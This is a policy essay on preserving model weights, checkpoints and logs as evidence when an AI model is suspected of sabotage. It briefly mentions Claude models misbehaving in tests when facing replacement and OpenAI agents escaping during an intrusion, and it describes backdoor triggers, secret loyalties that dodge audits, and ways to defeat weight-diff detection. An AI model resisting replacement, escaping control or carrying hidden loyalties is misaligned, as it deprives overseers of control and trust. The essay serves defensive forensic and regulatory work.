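A developer could also be bound through its clients. If the client in the coding case were a defence contractor that sent covered source code to the developer's servers, it would have to ensure that the developer, as its cloud provider, preserved system images after an incident. Those images would probably include the weights in use, but they might not include the checkpoints or training data, because the developer would normally keep those on separate systems that never handled defence information.

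The Pentagon's July memo also covers "supply chain risk", which it defines to include an adversary's sabotage or malicious introduction of an "unwanted function". That definition fits a backdoor well, but this part of the rules governs which suppliers to exclude from national-security systems and does not require suppliers to keep evidence of what happened.

CIRCIA binds no AI developer yet. If the final rule resembles the draft, it will probably cover the leading ones. It would apply to any company above the small-business limit in a critical sector, including information technology, and to companies that knowingly supply such technology to the federal government. But it would not cover a fault that arose by accident in training, because its definition of a cyber incident requires someone to have acted "without lawful authority", as an intruder who rewrote the weights clearly would have.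 In the coding case, the developer doesn't know on day 0 which of these happened. It might not reasonably believe it had been attacked until after day 3, when the retrained model had already replaced the old one.

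## Logs held by hosts and the duty to delete personal data

In the coding case so far, the developer has run the model on its own servers and kept the logs. If the client had instead used the model through a cloud company or run a downloaded copy, the developer might have the faulty weights but no record of the model's outputs. The company holding the logs may have promised its customers to delete them, and data-protection law may require it to do so if the logs concern people in Europe.

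### Who holds the evidence

| Holder | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, checkpoints, training records | Logs of use on other companies' machines |
| Cloud provider that rents out computers | Disks, account records, network records | Any knowledge of which files matter |
| Inference provider that runs models for others | The version it served, its settings, requests and answers | Training records |
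| Model repository | Uploaded files, their history, the uploader's account, download records | Records of what people did with their copies |
| Business customer | Its own prompts, the answers and the resulting software | The weights and other customers' logs |

Any of these companies can destroy evidence without knowing that it matters. An inference provider that compresses a model or adds its own system prompt may have the only copy of what the client used. When the developer sends a corrected model, the provider will normally replace the old one, and it has no reason to keep a copy unless the developer explains what was wrong.

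Sometimes a host has no log to keep. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes a zero-retention service for businesses, which never logs prompts or answers. If the client had such a contract, the client's copies of them would be the only record of what the model did to its software.

Developers have started to disagree about whether they can safely offer zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now requires 30 days' retention from business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because a sophisticated attack can be spread over many requests. In August, OpenAI was testing an alternative in which customers would store the logs themselves or OpenAI would store them encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both cases, OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety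 signal.

OpenAI's alternative could work well for a customer that discovers sabotage and wants to help investigators. But the developer would need every other customer's cooperation to find out whether the model had harmed them too. The signal may not help detect such harm, since OpenAI designed it to detect misuse by customers.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so thousands of people may have the weights. The developer can hardly destroy every copy, and an investigator can use a hash to check that two copies match. The logs are harder to collect because they are scattered among all the companies that run the model, and nobody has a complete list of everyone who runs it. Someone running it on a laptop may keep no logs at all.

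### When a company controls another company's logs

Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side in a lawsuit demand relevant material in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Subject to Inquiry explains that control can include files on a vendor's servers if a company has the legal right or the practical ability to obtain them. Federal courts disagree about whether practical ability alone is enough.

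The test also applies to the injured party, which in the coding case is the client. If the client's contract lets it export its logs, or if it could ask the host to pause deletion, a court may well decide that it controls them. The client should therefore ask the host to save the logs as soon as it expects to sue.

The test is less helpful when a developer stores logs that its customers control. In a July filing in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the New York Times, said OpenAI had denied having possession, custody or control of the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations. OpenAI's argument is reasonable because each customer's administrators decide how long to keep those conversations. But if an investigator asks the customer for the logs, the customer may say that they are on OpenAI's servers.

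A litigant can also subpoena a host that isn't part of the lawsuit. The host usually has no duty to save anything until the subpoena arrives, and the law may bar it from complying. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* warns that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal privacy law, may prohibit AI providers from giving users' conversations to civil litigants. The client could consent to the release of its own logs but would struggle to get those of other customers.

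### The government's 90-day request

The same law gives the government a much faster way to stop deletion. Section 2703(f), in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, requires a provider of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve "records and other evidence in its possession" if a government agency asks, while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must keep the material for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. No judge has to approve the request, and the provider doesn't hand anything over until the legal process arrives.

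Cloud companies fit the law most easily. According to the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records*, a remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services". An inference provider does this too, and a public model repository stores files for its users. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many AI chatbots probably fall into both of the law's categories of provider. Stanford CIS (2026) discusses a federal agent's affidavit that treated OpenAI as covered but didn't make clear which kind of provider it was, citing three subsections in a row.

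It is less clear whether the government can use the request to preserve a developer's own weights. The phrase "other evidence" is broad, and the developer possesses the weights on its disks. However, the section is about customers' communications and records, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover the developer's own weights. That argument is weaker for a malicious model that a customer uploaded to a repository, because the repository is storing the file for the customer. A company that runs a model only for its own staff probably isn't a remote computing service, because it doesn't offer computing services to the public.

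The request also can't restore deleted logs or make a zero-retention provider start recording. In the coding case, a request on day 5 would save the logs from day −25 to day 3, when the faulty model went out of service. The developer would have to keep them until day 95, or day 185 if the agency renewed the request. A request on day 45 would save none of them. The agency therefore has to learn of the problem early, but this power doesn't require anyone to report it.

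Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, providers have to preserve material in their possession, custody or control wherever in the world they store it, so the duty would also cover logs stored abroad.

### What a repository should do with a malicious model

A repository that finds a backdoored model has to stop people from downloading it, but it shouldn't delete its own copy. The uploader may have deleted theirs, and copies that other people downloaded don't show which account uploaded the file or what the earlier versions contained.

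The repository should move every version of the model to encrypted storage that its public servers can't reach. It should keep the upload history, the account and login records, and the list of accounts that downloaded the model with the files. It should publish the files' hashes so that anyone with a copy can recognise it, and tell the developer of the original model if the malicious one is an altered version. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash, so the repository should also warn people who have published models based on the malicious one.

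US law already requires hosts to preserve some other dangerous material. A provider that reports child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse must preserve the reported content for a year, a period Congress extended from 90 days in 2024. No general equivalent covers sabotaged models, so a repository that deletes one to protect its users may not be breaking any law.

Most backdoored models are a small risk to store, even after the repository has called them dangerous, because the backdoor does nothing while the file sits unused. The download records are more sensitive because they show which companies and researchers were using which models. The repository needs these records to warn people, but could delete them sooner than the weights.

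### The ChatGPT log order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. In January 2024, the newspaper asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI kept most conversations, but normally removed conversations within 30 days of users deleting them. After 30 days, it also removed requests and answers from its API, which businesses use to build products on its models.

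The publishers asked for a court order a year later. In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, Wang still had no satisfactory answer and ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). This applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

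In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider. It said the order would break its agreements with businesses, require significant engineering work, and stop it from honouring a user's wish to delete a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status. OpenAI also argued that the publishers didn't need the deleted conversations, because it had kept tens of billions of others, more than any expert could read.

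On 16 May Wang denied the request, having seen no evidence that the deleted conversations resembled the rest. If a user had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted their conversations, a sample of the surviving conversations would miss the behaviour in dispute. When OpenAI appealed, the district judge, Sidney Stein, agreed that this was a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

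An employee who had planted a backdoor in a coding model would probably test it and then delete the test conversations to hide the sabotage. Any retention rule that exempts deleted conversations would therefore allow some of the most useful evidence to be lost.

Still, OpenAI was right that the order was extremely broad, since it covered hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang told the company at a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public. According to OpenAI, Wang also made clear that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI stored the preserved logs in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

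The two sides agreed in October to end the arrangement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save newly deleted logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to website domains chosen by the publishers, wherever the requests came from. The agreement did not affect Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, so OpenAI could still face sanctions for losing logs that the order no longer covered.

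The order lasted about four and a half months. It came nearly 16 months after the publishers' first letter and could not save data that OpenAI had already deleted. The same delay would do even more harm to an investigation of a sabotaged model, because the most useful logs may come from the first weeks.

The publishers and OpenAI also disputed which of the surviving logs the publishers could see. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted a sample of 20 million. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI then offered to search the sample for the publishers' works and hand over only the matches. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, because a complete analysis had to include the conversations that looked irrelevant. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, according to the ABA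 Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions.

In July the News Plaintiffs filed a new motion for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had kept deleting logs despite the May order. They said OpenAI had replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also accused it of destroying nearly all its API logs and of compressing tens of billions of conversations in a way that made them unsearchable.

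These are the publishers' allegations. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's chronology, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, has entries up to 30 October 2026 and lists no ruling on the motion. If the allegations are true, an explicit court order did not reliably stop a system designed to delete data from doing so.

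### What European law allows a company to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so most of the conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data concerns logs. Training data can also contain personal data, and European regulators have said that a model trained on it isn't automatically anonymous. But a snapshot of the weights raises far fewer privacy problems than a month of logged conversations.

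Under the GDPR's storage-limitation principle, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for its purpose. A related principle, data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" (quoted in Troutman). People can also demand that a company erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully.

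Despite the right to erasure, a company can refuse to delete personal data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It can also refuse to delete data that the law of the EU or a member state requires it to keep. An American preservation order doesn't qualify for this second exception, though a company facing one might still rely on the exception for legal claims.

In the coding case, the exception for legal claims should let the developer keep the client's logs once a dispute is likely. It is a much weaker reason to keep all other customers' conversations in case another customer was also a victim. Once the AI Act's six-month log rule applies, it would be a suitable legal obligation to justify keeping logs from high-risk systems.

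Hosts such as inference providers often handle personal data on a customer's behalf, which makes them "processors" under the GDPR. A processor must follow the customer's instructions, and when the service ends it must delete or return the data, as the customer chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep a copy. A host that suspects sabotage could therefore break the law if it keeps personal data as evidence after the customer tells it to delete the data.

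American privacy law gives companies less of an excuse to delete data. Troutman describes an Ohio case in which a company expecting a trademark lawsuit cut the retention period for its Slack messages from indefinite to seven days, saying it wanted to reduce its liability under California's privacy law. The court found that the law hadn't required the deletion, and instructed the jury to presume that the deleted messages were unfavourable to the company. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan similarly conclude from the ChatGPT orders that a company facing a privacy conflict should separate the data instead of destroying it.

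### What a clear statute would change

A European statute requiring preservation after a suspected compromise would give companies a legal obligation to cite when someone demanded erasure, and hosts could keep logs despite a customer's instruction to delete them. It would also reduce the commercial disadvantage of keeping evidence, because competitors would have to follow the same rule. Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow", as Axios quotes it.

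An American statute would do the same for contracts governed by American law, but it wouldn't satisfy the GDPR's exception for legal obligations. A developer with customers on both continents would need a matching European rule, or would have to treat European logs differently, as OpenAI and the publishers did when they agreed to exclude them. But if the sabotaged client were in Germany, excluding European logs would leave out the relevant ones.

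Even a clear European statute would have to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years. In 2020 it accepted a narrower power to make providers preserve data they already held, for a limited time, to investigate serious crime. Those cases concerned who contacted whom, and when. Conversations with a chatbot are usually more revealing, so the court would probably strike down a rule that made every developer store all of them permanently. A rule that made developers preserve existing logs temporarily after a specific event would have a much better chance of being upheld.

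### Keeping less, or keeping it locked

| Design | How it protects users | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only sessions linked to the suspected trigger | The company deletes nearly everyone else's conversations | Victims with a different trigger, and normal sessions for comparison |
| Pseudonymise: replace names with codes | Readers can't easily identify people | A trigger that is itself a name or place |
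| Seal the complete logs | Nobody can read them without authorisation | Time, while waiting for authorisation |
| Delete on a fixed date | Storage can't become permanent | Evidence needed after that date |

Keeping only the suspicious sessions protects privacy best, but it requires investigators to know what to look for. Suppose the developer keeps only sessions from the client that complained. If the real trigger is a payment library that this client and six others use, the other six clients' logs will be deleted on schedule. The remaining logs will then seem to confirm the mistaken theory that someone targeted one company.

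Even if the theory is right, investigators need ordinary sessions for comparison. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggested that models write some insecure code without any sabotage, so a handful of insecure answers to one client would prove little on their own. Wang's reason for ordering all 20 million conversations applies here too.

A random sample of other customers' logs would help with comparison, but it could easily miss a backdoor that rarely activates. If the backdoor activated 100 times in a month, a 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one case. If it activated ten times, the chance would fall to about 10%.

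Pseudonymising logs can hide a backdoor's trigger, because the trigger may itself be a name. If the names were replaced, logs of the German backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would show the model changing language for no visible reason. Heavy redaction can do similar damage. The News Plaintiffs quote Wang as calling the first version of the 20 million conversations "unusable" because OpenAI had redacted so much. It would be better to give investigators a pseudonymised working copy and lock away the original, which they could consult when a missing name might matter. Under the GDPR, the pseudonymised copy would still be personal data for the company that held the key.

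Sealing the logs is therefore the best starting point when nobody knows the trigger. The developer would encrypt the complete logs and split the key with an outside custodian, so that neither could read them alone. Investigators could run approved searches, such as one for answers that removed a security check, and open only the matching sessions. A suspected executive couldn't browse the evidence, and couldn't delete it either because the custodian would hold a second copy.

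The custodian should also run the computers that investigators use. A neutral operator would have avoided a dispute that arose in November 2024, when the publishers complained that OpenAI engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from a machine the company had provided for inspecting its training data. OpenAI says that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost.

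A sealed archive of everyone's conversations is still a serious intrusion and an attractive target for thieves, so it should be temporary. Because storage is cheap, the time limit has to come from privacy law. One reasonable design would freeze all the logs for 90 days while investigators looked for the trigger. The developer would then keep the matching sessions and a comparison sample, and delete the rest. The custodian could enforce the deadline by destroying its part of the key on the expiry date, unless a court or regulator had extended it.

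## Whether suspicion alone should trigger a duty to preserve

A law requiring developers to preserve their logs for 90 days would have to specify when the 90 days begin. If the period began at the first suspicion of a compromise, developers would often have to preserve logs when no compromise had happened, but much of the evidence might already be gone if the law waited for proof.

None of the authors cited so far makes the whole case for a duty that begins with suspicion, but their findings suggest an argument with five premises:

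1. Repairing a model can destroy evidence that nobody can recreate.
2. Developers won't reliably keep that evidence unless the law requires it.
3. Existing duties begin too late.
4. A law can define suspicion clearly enough for companies to apply it.
5. The delay, security risks and false alarms would be tolerable.

If any of these is false, a weaker measure than a legal duty might be better.

### Evidence that survives a repair

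Repairs often fail, which is a serious objection to the claim that they destroy evidence. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested a repair on backdoored image classifiers. The researchers searched the models for alternative triggers, patterns that cause the same misbehaviour as the attacker's own, and then retrained the models to classify images containing these patterns correctly. On one standard image dataset, the patterns still worked more than 95% of the time for three kinds of backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) notes that standard safety training can also fail to remove backdoors from language models. An investigator might therefore still find the backdoor in the repaired model.

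Nobody knows in advance which repairs will fail. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether researchers can detect and remove secret loyalties after training. Until they can do so reliably, a developer needs the original weights to check its repair.

Some new methods also need the exact weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors in small language models that answered factual questions. In one model, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made it agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar subtracted the weights of a trusted earlier version from those of the suspect model, then measured how strongly the difference acted on each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compared the scores with those from a few clean models.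 After this comparison, "ledger" ranked highest. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model.

If the developer had already retrained the model, the difference would reflect the repair as well as the backdoor, which would probably make the trigger harder to find. If it had deleted the trusted version, it could not compute the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) examines several other methods that need the same pair of models.

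A skilled attacker can defeat Khilar's method of recovering backdoor triggers. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for the weight changes that the method measures, the method recovered none of the triggers, although the backdoors worked every time. But in all eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, and the method missed it only because another token scored higher elsewhere. A better method might find the trigger if the developer has kept the weights.

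Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical examination of them. The proofs cover particular kinds of network and don't apply to an attacker who can only poison the training data. But an insider who could edit the weights directly might leave little evidence in them, and investigators would then depend on the access logs.

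Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a developer has high confidence in a link between a financial assistant's bad advice and poisoned training examples. The regulator reaches much weaker conclusions, partly because the model has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that comparing weights can indicate a cause but doesn't automatically prove it. This is a good reason to keep other evidence too, but the original weights are still just as hard to replace.

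### What developers keep by choice

At least one developer already promises to keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic said it would keep the weights of every model that it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, users become attached to particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and, most speculatively, the models themselves might have interests that matter. Preserving evidence was not among the reasons it gave.

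Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the commitments went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

Under a promise like Anthropic's, the developer of the coding model would probably keep the faulty weights, but "publicly released models" might mean only the versions a company announces. One product name can cover several sets of weights, as GPT-4o's did, so a version that ran for a few weeks before a repair might not count as a separate model.

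Anthropic's promise does not mention logs, training data or intermediate checkpoints, and it does not require an outsider to hold a copy. It also excludes models the company abandons during training, unless employees were already using them heavily. Still, the promise shows that a developer may keep weights for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. The argument that developers won't preserve evidence voluntarily is therefore stronger for logs, which cost more to keep, contain private conversations and can show whom a model harmed.

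Companies may also fear the consequences of keeping evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that don't. A developer that saves a faulty model has a similar problem, because a client could later use the model as evidence against it.

If the suspected compromise is a secret loyalty, the people who control deletion may be suspects. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says a model could be secretly loyal to an executive at an AI company. It also describes a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats company leaders and state actors as the greatest concern, and notes that senior executives have direct access to the systems that train models.

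An executive willing to sabotage a model would probably be willing to break a preservation rule too. But deleting checkpoints and logs usually takes other people's help, and a legal duty would give those people a reason to refuse. The duty would also be easier to enforce, because a regulator could show that files were missing without proving who had planted the loyalty.

### How late the existing duties start

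Outsiders took weeks to act after the July intrusion into Hugging Face, even though the incident was public. The Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues sent their preservation letter three weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the last record of the attack on 12 August, before Alabama announced its subpoena.

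OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve evidence had probably begun by 20 July, when it linked its models to an intrusion that the victim had reported to law enforcement. That duty is probably enough for a public incident with an angry victim, but it doesn't help in the coding case, where the developer replaces the weights on day 3 and the client doesn't write until day 20.

CISA's rule for critical infrastructure may soon narrow this gap. A new AI law would then mainly extend the duty to preserve to cases where the developer hasn't yet ruled out an accident, or where the person who changed the model had permission to work on it.

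### Choosing a trigger

A duty triggered by any anomaly would fall hardest on the developers that test most. Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated tests at every checkpoint. If a developer ran 1,000 tests on each of 100 checkpoints, and one result in 1,000 looked odd by chance, it would have 100 alarms in a single training run, while a rival that ran no tests would have none.

Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with reporting rules. If a company has to report only what it learns in a risk assessment, and nothing sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. They suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. A preservation law could also set a minimum by requiring some tests for tampering. Combining and anonymising evidence would help less, because an investigator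 needs the weights of one identifiable model.

If the duty began only after a compromise was confirmed, most false alarms would not trigger it, but developers would have an incentive to leave investigations unfinished. A regulator's order would set a clear start date, but the regulator could issue one only after hearing about the problem.

Reasonable belief seems a better standard, but that depends on what the developer has to believe. Representative Moran's reporting bill in the U.S. House applies once a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a listed event has occurred. On day 0 of the coding case, the developer might reasonably believe that an accident was more likely than sabotage, and might still believe it when the retrained model went live. The Pentagon's clause for defence contractors is wider, because it covers breaches in which a loss "may have occurred".

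The wider wording suits a preservation duty better. The duty could begin when specific facts would lead a competent engineer to treat a compromise as a realistic explanation, even if it wasn't the most likely one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell investigators to consider that a model may have done harm while working normally, and note that different causes can look alike from outside. A company should not have to establish the cause before deciding whether to preserve evidence, because it needs that evidence to establish the cause.

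The table below uses this wider meaning of reasonable belief.

| Case | Any anomaly | Reasonable belief | Confirmed finding | Regulator's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One odd evaluation result | Duty begins at once | Begins if the result recurs without an ordinary explanation | Probably never begins | Probably never begins |
| Anonymous tip about an executive | Unclear, because the model has done nothing odd | Begins if the tip contains details that someone can check | Probably begins too late | Begins only if the regulator hears of the tip |
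| Poisoned data found before training ends | Begins with every suspicious document | Begins if the examples look planted | Depends on whether the finding must concern the data or the model | Probably never begins |
| Sabotage still under way | Begins at once | Begins within hours or days | May begin after the attacker has deleted records | Probably begins too late |
| Compromised open-weight model | Begins with the first complaint | Begins when a credible report reaches the developer or host | Begins when someone reproduces the fault | Reaches only companies the regulator knows about |

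### Hard cases

One odd evaluation result shouldn't require a company to stop deleting logs. Engineers can save the transcript and keep the checkpoint while they repeat the test. If an uncompromised model gives a particular bad answer 1% of the time, one bad answer in 100 runs is normal, while five or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The law could reasonably set a lower threshold for preserving weights than for preserving logs, since weights are cheap to store and raise fewer privacy problems. For example, it could require the developer to keep the weights for 30 days after a test suggests tampering, but to preserve logs only once there is a reasonable belief that the model was compromised.

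An anonymous tip that an executive has given a model a secret loyalty is a harder case, because the developer can't easily check it by questioning the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested whether an audit could distinguish the real beneficiary, a politician, from four other politicians whose names were substituted. When the auditor knew only a name, the results for the real beneficiary were much like those for the others. When it also knew the condition that activated the loyalty, a set of simpler tests elicited loyal answers 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. A tip that named the executive but not the condition might therefore never be confirmed, even if it was true.

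If any tip were enough, a rival or a resentful employee could force a company to preserve its records by sending one email. The law could require the tip to include something that can be checked, such as a date, a file or an account. The company could then preserve the weights and access logs for the relevant period without keeping every customer's conversations. If the tip accuses an executive, someone who doesn't report to that executive should decide what to preserve. The logs might also clear the executive. The attorneys general's August letter demanded that OpenAI not punish employees for protected whistleblowing, and a preservation law would need similar protection for people who send such tips.

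Poisoned documents found before training ends may be the best evidence of who attacked, even though they have not harmed anyone. The natural response is to delete them and continue, but that would destroy the evidence. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would need to plant about 287 million tokens for enough of it to get through, which is less than 0.0003% of the training data in their example. If 250 documents got through, the filter would have caught roughly 250,000 others, many of which might carry metadata pointing to their source.

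A dataset collected from the internet always contains some malicious text, so a duty triggered by each rejected document would never end. It makes more sense for the duty to begin when there are signs of planning, such as thousands of similar examples from new accounts. The developer wouldn't have to record every step of training, which Banerjee and Aarne think would create major storage bottlenecks. It could keep the rejected documents and the checkpoints from before and after the model trained on the suspect data, then resume training.

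If sabotage is still under way, an ordinary litigation hold could warn the saboteur. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers attacks by outsiders, insiders, misaligned AI systems or some combination of these. A company-wide email telling staff to stop deleting files could reach any of these attackers, including an AI agent with access to the company's messages. The duty should therefore let a small team secretly copy records to storage that the suspect accounts can't reach. The duty shouldn't require the company to leave an intruder's access open to collect more evidence.

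When an open-weight model is compromised, the weights are rarely at risk of being lost because so many people have copies. The developer's training records and the host's upload history are easier to lose, so the duty should mainly cover those and should not bind everyone who downloads the model. An American law would have little power over a foreign developer, but it could still require an American repository to keep the files and account records.

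### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

In the coding case, taking the model offline would protect the client fastest and leave the weights unchanged. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in July that would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. But only one client appears to be affected, and a shutdown would cut off all the others.

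Turning off the machines running the model could destroy short-lived evidence. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, investigators can in principle use a computer's main memory to recover the state of the program that runs a model. They mostly cannot yet recover what was in an AI chip's memory. The developer could stop sending requests to the machines but leave them running until someone has copied the main memory.

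Repairing the model without keeping a copy of its weights makes sense only if copying would significantly delay the repair. Copying and checking the weights takes an hour or two, and engineers could do it during the three days of retraining.

Copying everything before the repair would be much slower. The 1,400 terabytes of full checkpoints in the earlier cost estimate would take about 13 days to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. A sensible rule would require the developer to copy only what the repair was about to change and to keep the rest without copying it.

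The client also doesn't have to use the faulty model for those three days, because on day 0 the developer could move the client to an earlier version that passed the same tests. The faulty weights would remain in storage, and the engineers would have time to copy them. If every usable earlier version had the same fault, the developer might have to suspend the service for that client.

In an emergency where minutes mattered, such as a model attacking a hospital's network, responders would need a safety exception like the one in aviation. To discourage abuse, the law could require them to explain in writing, within a day, why they had no time to make a copy.

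### Who should hold the copy

A stored copy of a compromised model is a security risk, especially if it still has a dangerous ability that the repair removed. RAND, a research organisation, warned in its report on securing model weights that adequate protection would require much more investment than was usual at the time. A suspect may also be able to destroy the copy, depending on who holds it.

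| Holder | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can already store and run the model, and no copy has to leave the company | A suspect may control the storage |
| An independent custodian | It has no stake in the result, and its copy survives if the developer closes | It is a new target for thieves and may lack the hardware to run the model |
| A government body | It may have the power to investigate as well as store | It could use the model for its own purposes, or could itself be suspected |

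The government is a poor default holder of the preserved model. The model may be secretly loyal to a state, and companies with customers abroad would struggle to promise confidentiality if an agency held their models. It would make more sense for the police or a national-security agency to take a copy under a court order when they have a particular reason not to trust the other holders.

In most cases the developer could keep the weights and give the custodian only a hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting training data with storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for any change, copies in separate places and regular hash checks. The same measures would suit a preserved model. At least one of the people who must approve its deletion should work outside the company.

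When a senior executive is a suspect, the custodian should also have an encrypted copy. The company could split the key, as with sealed logs, but this time between the custodian and a court-appointed lawyer.

A hash can show that a copy of the weights has not changed, but not that those weights produced the answers the client received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved material behind it. Recording the hash of the weights with each answer would provide part of this link. The developer would have to do this routinely, since it can't add the hashes reliably after a compromise.

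*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records of model versions, changes and training, and share them with investigators on request. For severe incidents, it suggests secure programmes that could give investigators deeper access, including to the model itself. In the coding case, the client's experts could submit prompts and read the answers without receiving the weights, but an investigator looking for the saboteur might need to examine the weights and training data. The investigator should run the model on machines with no internet connection, a precaution that is easy to justify after OpenAI's agents escaped.

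The duty also needs an end date. For the weights, the extendable two-year period suggested earlier could run from the first suspicion. If the cause turned out to be an ordinary bug, the developer could ask to end the duty sooner by sending its reasons to the custodian and waiting 30 days for an objection. This would prevent a suspect from ending the investigation by declaring the fault harmless.

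Before deleting the model, the company would have to check whether it was still needed for another lawsuit or investigation. It should then delete investigators' working copies too, because a forgotten copy may have the weakest protection. The company could still choose to keep the model after the legal duty ends, as Anthropic has promised to do with its released models.

### Alternatives to a full duty

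| Option | What would probably survive in the coding case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The faulty weights, if the promise covers that version | The company can change the promise, and logs may not be included |
| Order on request | Whatever remains when the order arrives; by day 45, neither the weights nor the faulty model's logs | Someone outside has to know about the problem |
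| Safe harbour | The weights and 30 days of logs, if the developer chooses to use it | A guilty insider has little reason to use it |
| Duty from reasonable belief | The weights and most or all of the 30 days of logs, if the developer obeys | The company may deny that it had grounds for suspicion |

Banerjee and Aarne favour voluntary security frameworks written by the US standards agency, NIST, along with government-led tests of developers' defences and a centre for sharing threat information. They don't recommend a legal duty to preserve evidence, although they doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough investment in security. A voluntary framework would be easier to update as forensic methods improved. It could specify what a snapshot should contain, which would also be useful if Congress later made snapshots compulsory.

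Orders on request burden developers least, because most would never receive one. They would work much better alongside early reporting. Under Moran's bill, for instance, an order on the day after the report would come too late to save the weights but would still preserve about 25 days of the faulty model's logs.

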